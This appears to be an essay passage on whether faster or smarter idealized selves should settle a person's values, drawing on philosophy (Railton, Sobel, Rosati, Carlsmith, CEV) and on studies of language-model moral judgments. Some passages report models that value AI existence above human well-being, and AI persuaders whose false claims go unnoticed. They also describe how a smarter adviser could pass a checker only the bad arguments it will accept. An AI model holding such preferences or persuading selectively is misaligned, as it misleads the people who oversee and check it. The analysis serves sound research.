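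People who approve of sacrificing one person for five may also have different reasons. One may care more about the four extra lives, while another may just be less bothered by killing. Rehren describes a method called process dissociation that tries to separate these. It adds dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more harm than good, so that concern for outcomes and reluctance to harm both count against it. The standard calculation gives a person one score, *U*, for concern about outcomes and another, *D*, for reluctance to harm:

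*U* = (share of harmful acts she rejects when they do more harm than good) − (share she rejects when they do more good than harm)

*D* = (share she rejects when they do more good than harm) ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose Ana rejects 90% of the acts that do more harm than good and 60% of those that do more good than harm. Her *U* is 0.3 and her *D* is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Ben rejects 60% and 30%, so his *U* is also 0.3, but his *D* is only about 0.43. Ben approves of 70% of the acts that do more good than harm and Ana only 40%, but their equal *U* scores mean he is no more concerned about outcomes than she is. If abler people answered as Ben does, it would be wrong to conclude that their ability made them care more about saving lives. In the 12 studies that used this method, conditions that favoured deliberation raised *U* by 0.11 standard deviations, which again could have been chance.

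Even the time a person takes may reflect her ability. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* reports that medical students who spent longer on a test of moral competence scored higher, but psychology students who spent longer did not. The researchers warn that slowness might mean indecision or difficulty rather than deeper thought.

### Why trained thinkers still disagree

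Philosophers have argued about runaway trolley cases since Philippa Foot introduced them in 1967, and they still disagree despite ample time and training. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the much-discussed doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes using someone's death as a means of saving others from causing it as a side effect. About 60% thought that killing as a means was worse.

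Perhaps philosophers still disagree because they need more time. Sixty years is a tiny fraction of the reflection time assumed in speed-only idealization, and each philosopher has only one career, most of it spent on other subjects. If so, they should come to agree as they spend longer on the question.

Or they may need more ability. Byrd, a philosopher who studies reasoning, finds that philosophers who make more errors on reasoning tests tend towards certain views. Abler philosophers may see something the others miss, or the views may attract people who think in a particular way. Personality may matter too. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) reports that personality is related to philosophers' judgements about free will even when they have verifiable expertise on the subject.

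But there may be no single answer to find, in which case even minds with unlimited time and ability could still disagree. The present disagreement fits all three explanations. It may also make moral questions look harder to resolve than they are, because philosophers rarely write papers on questions they consider settled. We could tell the explanations apart only by seeing what happened as people gained far more time or ability than anyone has had.

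### Do AI models change their verdicts when they think?

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, and then with it on. For each scenario, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and named the ethical theory behind it.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed | Ethical theories that changed |
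|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed the models' stated justifications more often than their verdicts. Some of the changes are probably noise, since models gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios when asked the same question three times in the same mode. Even Qwen's average of 2,639 tokens is only a few pages.

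Without reasoning, the models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. When they reasoned, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on those 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. This rise probably overstates how much reasoning made the models converge, because Madur chose the 21 scenarios for their disagreement, and some answers would probably have moved closer together on any second attempt. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, which suggests that reasoning created some new disagreements on the other scenarios.

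Reasoning may do more for consistency. Madur included ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's race or age. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the sets, and with reasoning it varied within one. Ten sets are too few to be sure, but extra time should also help a person check whether they treat similar cases alike.

A model may also judge an act wrong and then do it anyway. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), researchers asked models to think about what was morally at stake before acting. Two models that had acted against their own stated judgements then followed them more closely. They improved more than they did after a non-moral task of the same length, so thinking time alone doesn't explain the improvement. For one of the two, just naming the relevant moral rule produced about a third of the improvement. When the researchers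 raised that model's reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens on sixteen scenarios, it made the same decision in twelve, and the other four decisions did not all change in the same direction.

The language a model reasons in can also affect its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared the verdicts eight models reached on the same stories when reasoning in English and in Chinese. Even in the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning was most similar, the verdict changed 14% of the time. If such similar reasoning can lead to different verdicts, it is harder to treat either one as the conclusion that reflection supports.

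### Consistent preferences in abler models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied ability instead of thinking time. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would show up as indecision.

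More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise choices are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The researchers could also describe these models' choices well by giving each option an average value and a variance. For example, if two options have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

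Ability may not be the cause, because the larger models also differed from the smaller ones in their training. The models answered with a single letter, so the experiment measured their immediate preferences, not what they would conclude after reflection. Choosing between two short descriptions is also much easier than acting on the same values in a complicated situation.

Consistency is also not evidence that the preferences are good. If someone reversed every choice a perfectly consistent model made, the reversed preferences would still contain no cycles and would fit the researchers' formula equally well. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models with coherent preferences valued AI systems' existence above human well-being.

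A person who removed every contradiction from her moral views still couldn't be sure they were correct, because many different sets of views are free of contradictions. Agreement with other people wouldn't prove her right either, since they might share her mistakes. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the majorities in two groups of philosophers gave opposite answers to the same question. Of those who read about deaths, 79% chose the gamble, while 68% of those who read about lives saved rejected it.

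## If a faster self and a smarter self disagreed about values, whose answer should count?

Suppose Ruth promised her dying brother that she would never sell his orchard, and nobody else knows about the promise. A buyer now offers her £300,000, which would pay for 3,000 operations to restore people's sight at £100 each. An AI that acts on what Ruth would want after reflection predicts what two idealized versions of her would conclude. The faster Ruth, who has the original Ruth's mind and has thought for a million years, would keep the orchard. The smarter Ruth, who has a far better mind, would sell it. The original Ruth could follow some of the smarter Ruth's reasons, but the rest depend on a concept the original Ruth can't grasp.

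The faster Ruth got stuck only if there is something she failed to reach, and philosophers disagree about whether there is.

### What could she have missed?

According to moral realists, some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, the faster Ruth could miss one, as a mathematician can miss a theorem, and a million years of effort might leave her with the wrong answer about the promise. It is harder to tell which Ruth is wrong. The smarter Ruth is better at mathematics and at predicting consequences, but realists still have to explain why those abilities would make her better at finding moral truths. She may also have lost something in becoming smarter, such as the loyalty that helped the original Ruth see why the promise mattered.

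Other philosophers think that what is valuable for a person depends on her own attitudes. Joe Carlsmith describes a version he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealization. A realist can agree that an ideal Ruth would favour the right action, since she would recognize that it was right, whereas a subjectivist thinks her favouring it is what makes it right for her.

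For a subjectivist, there is no independent truth about values for Ruth to miss. If the proper process is a million years of thought with her present mind, the faster Ruth has missed nothing, and the smarter Ruth has different values. If the proper process includes a better mind, the faster Ruth stopped short. So a subjectivist must choose between the two kinds of idealization before saying whether the faster Ruth is stuck.

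Carlsmith concedes that subjectivists must accept some strange cases, such as a perfectly consistent person who wants above all to eat bricks and makes no mistake by his own standards. Realists can say this person is mistaken, but then they must explain how anyone's reflection could detect facts that don't depend on it.

Realists and subjectivists can both call it a mistake to miss an implication of one's own values. Carlsmith imagines Cindy, who wants to raise people's average wellbeing but would drop this principle if she learned more about what it implies. For example, suppose the only people alive are ten people in torment, each at −100 wellbeing, and somebody could create ten more in torment at −90. This would raise the average to −95, so Cindy's principle recommends it. If that would horrify her because of how much she already cares about suffering, she has missed an implication of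 her own values.

Ruth's case might be like Cindy's. Perhaps the smarter Ruth has noticed that the original Ruth would never expect a stranger to keep such a promise at such a sacrifice. If so, she can probably point this out, and the original Ruth may well agree. It is much harder to know what to do if both idealized Ruths have worked out all the implications they can and still disagree.

### An adviser with unlimited powers

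Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what an improved version of her would want her to want. The improved version has unlimited cognitive and imaginative powers, knows everything about the person's psychology and circumstances, and makes no errors in reasoning. This improved self is therefore an extreme case of quality-enhanced idealization.

The adviser considers what she wants for the actual person. Asking what the improved version would want for herself can give the wrong answer. Someone who hopes to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and would have no wish to look it up. As an adviser, she would still tell her ordinary self to check.

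Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be able to motivate her and that she can be wrong about it when she knows too little. Loeb argues that no single theory can do justice to both. The two Ruths illustrate the difficulty, since the faster one is likely to have motives the original can share, while the smarter one is likely to know things the original has missed.

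### Can so different a self speak for her?

In 1994, David Sobel objected to advisers like Railton's, arguing that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make her unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent twenty years as a gambler won't experience a monastery as a lifelong monk does. The most plausible adviser would therefore live each possible life in turn, lose her memory of it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life among thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so she might still misjudge it, and Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad.

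Even a sane adviser might judge ordinary lives poorly. Once she was used to near-perfection, she might see Ruth's life as most people would see their own after severe brain damage, and decide that Ruth would be better off dead. The adviser's opinions would also change over time, so Ruth would have a different adviser at each moment, and nobody has shown which one Ruth should listen to.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations an adviser lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." Ruth may care more about her brother than about 3,000 strangers partly because she can imagine only a few people vividly. An adviser who could imagine every patient as vividly as her brother might lose that partiality. The faster Ruth would consider this a loss, even though the smarter Ruth would see it as a correction.

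In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that anyone could compare all their options from a single point of view. This challenges the common thought that people could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. She also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review.

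Murphy compares such objections to those philosophers raised against John Rawls, who based principles of justice on what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Critics asked why an agreement between imaginary people should bind real ones. Ruth could likewise ask why she should obey a woman who doesn't exist and whose reasons mean nothing to her.

Rosati also complains that such theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Ruth already wishes she cared more about strangers, the smarter Ruth can claim to be closer to what Ruth wants to be. But this reply gives the smarter Ruth no authority if the original Ruth has no such wish.

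Rosati also defends a more general principle, that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. If this is true, and Ruth can't care about the value the smarter Ruth has discovered, then that value isn't part of her good. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for the principle and concludes that none works. The principle also seems too strict. A woman may be too depressed to care about her friends and still be better off for having them. Rosati's defenders could answer that she is capable of caring because she would care if she recovered. But then they need to explain why recovering from depression is the right kind of change and acquiring a better mind isn't.

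### Is the faster self any safer?

Speed-only idealization avoids some of these problems. The faster Ruth still has an ordinary mind, so she has less reason to regard ordinary minds as brain-damaged. She can probably explain most of her conclusions to the original Ruth, although it might take years. She also still finds it easier to imagine one brother than 3,000 patients.

Carlsmith likes to imagine consulting a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited energy and patience. The ghost isn't much smarter than he is and can't understand anything that his own brain couldn't. He trusts it more for this reason, because he knows what he is dealing with. But the ghost has more than extra time, since it can watch other people's lives closely, whereas someone alone in a library can only read about them.

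The other objections still apply to the faster Ruth, and some are stronger in her case. She has a million years to change her mind, so she has even more advisers to choose from, and because of path dependence, a different reading order might have given her different ones. She has time to try 12,500 lives of eighty years each, but with a human memory she would probably remember only the last few well enough to compare them.

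The faster Ruth has also lost some of the limitations that shape what people value. Suppose the original Ruth gave up three summers to nurse her brother. That was generous because she won't have many summers. The faster Ruth has had a million, so she may have trouble remembering why giving up three mattered.

### No official way to idealize someone

Carlsmith argues that subjectivists can't identify one procedure as the authoritative way to idealize a person. In one example, he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him an ideal world full of tiny mirrors that bounce light around in intricate patterns. This world isn't conscious, and galaxy Joe can explain its appeal only by comparing it to happiness and abstract jazz. Carlsmith would be happy with a world of puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would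 be a terrible mistake, and Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe him.

Facts alone don't tell a person how to settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Ruth could know everything about orchards and eye surgery and still not know how much a promise should count. So a subjectivist who wants to justify a procedure without mentioning the person's attitudes needs one that does more than supply facts. But if the procedure also tells her to trust simple principles over her intuitions, or to decide calmly rather than passionately, it contains value judgements that someone has to justify.

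The subjectivist could instead let the person's actual attitudes determine how she is idealized. But she may have no settled view about how that should be done, or several conflicting ones. This approach also makes her opinions about idealization immune from criticism, even though she could be as mistaken about this as about anything else. Some people would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs before they had learned much.

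Asking which procedure she would choose after idealization doesn't help, because the answer depends on which procedure idealizes her first. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough either, because brainwashing could also produce approval. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would afterwards be glad he had, but that doesn't show whether the novel enlightened or corrupted him.

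Every stopping point also looks arbitrary. If someone proposed that ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, he would want to know why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

If all reasonable procedures led to the same values, the choice between them wouldn't matter. Carlsmith thinks such convergence is possible but doesn't count on it. Even without full convergence, nearly all of a person's plausible idealized selves might agree about some things, for example that she shouldn't devote her life to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers. Their conclusions are facts about what she would think in certain conditions, and she still has to decide how to respond to them.

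This is a strong argument against treating either Ruth as the final authority, but it doesn't refute moral realism. If there are independent moral truths, some procedures could be better than others at finding them. The argument is also easier for a person to act on than for an AI. Carlsmith can keep listening to his advisers for as long as he likes, but an AI that has to act needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

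CEV's supporters haven't settled the matter either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes idealized people who "could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments." The faster Ruth qualifies if considering an argument only means reading it and thinking hard about it, but she may need a better mind if it means understanding the argument.

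### Warnings and instructions

Yudkowsky suggests a compromise for cases where a person can no longer understand her idealized self. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks an AI should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but he doesn't think it should fill their lives with more. As the extrapolation becomes more distant or less certain, the weight given to "do this" should fall much faster than the weight given to "don't do that."

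One reason for this asymmetry is that a warning usually leaves more options open than an instruction does. If Ruth obeys a mistaken warning against selling the orchard to one buyer, she can still keep it, give it away or sell it to someone else, whereas if she obeys a mistaken instruction to sell, she may never get it back.

Under the rule, the AI should wait rather than sell Ruth's orchard for her, because the instruction to sell depends on a concept she can't grasp. If the two selves swapped opinions and the smarter Ruth thought the sale would be a disaster, the AI should take that seriously even if she couldn't explain why.

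However, waiting means some people will stay blind for longer. The wording of a conclusion can also be misleading. "Don't let the orchard stay in the family" sounds like a warning but amounts to an instruction to get rid of it. Yudkowsky's better test is how much of the possible future a conclusion rules out. An AI needs less agreement among people's idealized selves to avoid a few specific outcomes than to steer everyone towards a single outcome.

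The test matters for moral progress. Yudkowsky wants CEV to detect practices that seem normal now but that people will eventually find as horrifying as slavery, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Banning schools would change nearly everyone's life, whereas banning the caging of chimpanzees would leave most of human life as it is, so by his test an AI should demand much more agreement before banning schools.

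Yudkowsky partly withdrew the compromise in the same essay. He came to think that such rules might make it too hard for people's idealized selves to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He now saw the rules as suited to a society people might like to live in, and would include them in the initial design only if they didn't get in the way of improving it.

### Reflecting first, then choosing enhancements

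An AI could also combine the two kinds of idealization. In one design, Ruth first reflects with the mind she has and then decides which enhancements to accept. This partly answers Rosati, because the smarter self's authority comes from Ruth's own choice about what kind of person to become.

Suppose Ruth thinks for a thousand years and still believes she should keep her promise to her brother not to sell the orchard. She then asks for a larger working memory and a better grasp of abstract ideas, but refuses any change that might weaken her loyalty to him. If the enhanced Ruth also keeps the promise, this is weak evidence that she should, because Ruth protected the loyalty in advance. If Ruth hadn't protected it and the enhanced Ruth sold the orchard, the enhancement might have changed her mind just by weakening her loyalty.

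She could learn more by enhancing several copies of herself, some with her loyalty protected and some without. If only the unprotected copies decided to sell, she would have reason to suspect that the enhancement had changed their feelings and not just improved their reasoning. If even the protected copies decided to sell, they would probably have found a reason that a loyal person could accept.

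The weakness of this design is that Ruth chooses the enhancements before she has the better mind. She may not know which of her limits matter, especially if she lacks a concept she can't imagine. After a thousand years, she may also be so attached to her conclusions that she refuses all enhancements. The faster Ruth's answer would then win by default, even if the smarter Ruth had noticed something important.

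### Raising ability in small steps

Ruth could instead become smarter gradually, with each version of her deciding whether to take the next step. Each version would easily understand the next, much as most people at thirty have a fair idea of what they will be like at thirty-one.

Each version must approve the next step before it happens, because the new Ruth is likely to approve of whatever produced her. But even a hundred sincere approvals don't show that the first Ruth would approve of the last. Suppose by step 20 she can imagine the patients much more vividly, by step 50 she thinks a promise to a dead person is important but not decisive, and at step 80 she sells the orchard. The original Ruth might have refused outright to become someone who would sell, even though no version objected to becoming the next one.

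The original self might be wrong to reject her later selves' values. Many adults have opinions that would have appalled them at fifteen, and few think their fifteen-year-old selves should have had a veto. How the values changed seems more important. Each version could write down why she changed her mind, so that the original could study the reasons in order. If the reasons persuade her after a long education, the later selves have a good claim to speak for her. But if they can report only that they felt a little less loyal after each enhancement, the process has changed her values without giving her a reason.

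At some point, perhaps step 60, the original Ruth will no longer be able to follow the notes. The AI could let the Ruth of step 59 speak for her and treat every later version as a source of warnings. The Ruth of step 59 hasn't decided to sell, so the orchard stays in the family for now. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because a better teacher might have helped the original Ruth follow the notes to step 65, but at least it depends on what she can understand.

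### Letting the smarter self find the arguments

In the remaining design, the smarter Ruth looks for arguments and the original, with as much time as she needs, checks them. The design relies on the fact that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, 2,027,651,281 is the product of two primes. Someone who looked for them by dividing by each prime in turn would need more than 4,000 divisions, but if she were given the answer, 44,021 × 46,061, she could check it with one multiplication.

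Some moral arguments are like this. Cindy might go for years without thinking of the ten extra people in torment, but once someone describes them, she can check in a minute that her principle recommends creating them. The smarter Ruth could be very useful for finding contradictions and unnoticed consequences, because the original Ruth can confirm them herself.

Checking works less well when an argument leaves something out. Every statement might be true and every step valid, yet one missing fact could reverse the conclusion. To notice the omission, Ruth has to think of the fact herself, which is the kind of thing she needed help finding. A second smart adviser could look for omissions, but Ruth would then have to judge between two minds that both argue better than she does.

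The smarter Ruth's freedom to choose among arguments is also a danger. Suppose the original Ruth catches 999 of every 1,000 bad arguments. If the smarter Ruth tested 10,000 bad arguments on an accurate model of the original, the model would accept about ten, and she could present only those. Even without malice, she would find bad arguments along with good ones if she just looked for arguments the original would accept.

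### Being convinced and having checked

Experiments on persuasion suggest that people can't rely on how convinced they feel. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human experts tried to change people's minds about British policy issues in written conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard defended, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different human groups.

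The AI systems seem to have won largely by providing more information. They made about 37 factual claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against an AI.

These claims had about the same association with persuasion whether they were accurate or inaccurate, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

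Ruth would have a great advantage over the people in these experiments, because she could stop after every claim. If she spent an hour checking each of 37 claims, a quarter-hour conversation would take her most of a working week. But slowing the conversation down might not protect her. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why the number of claims matters. People might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and Ruth could guard against that by checking the items one at a time. Or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds irresistible. In that case, a smarter self who knew Ruth well might need only one claim, and if it were about values, she couldn't look it up.

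She could also wait before acting on an argument. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Ruth still found an argument convincing a year later, she could be more confident that it hadn't just overwhelmed her in the moment. This is only a rough test, because people forget good arguments too.

Suppose the smarter Ruth argues that a promise matters because someone relies on it. Her brother is dead and no longer relies on anything, so, she says, selling the orchard would wrong nobody and would let 3,000 people see. Ruth first checks the facts by getting the orchard valued, asking surgeons what the operation costs, and finding out how many patients the charity really treats.

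Then she tests the claim that promises matter only because people rely on them. She would be angry if she knew a friend planned to ignore her will, which suggests that living people rely on promises about what will happen after they die. The smarter Ruth answers that nobody else knows about this promise, so selling the orchard can't weaken anyone's trust. Ruth then imagines secretly breaking a promise to a living friend who never finds out. She thinks this would still be wrong, even though it wouldn't damage the friend's trust, so she rejects the claim.

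The smarter Ruth agrees that her own argument was incomplete, and says that the rest depends on the concept Ruth can't grasp. Ruth has confirmed how much good the sale would do, and found that the part of the argument she understands doesn't justify breaking her promise. She could accept the rest only by trusting the smarter Ruth.

She might have good reason to do that if she had checked a hundred of the smarter Ruth's earlier arguments and found them all honest and sound. But she would learn mostly about the smarter Ruth's reasoning from those checks. She still wouldn't know whether understanding the missing concept would be enough to make her care about it, or whether she would first have to become someone else.
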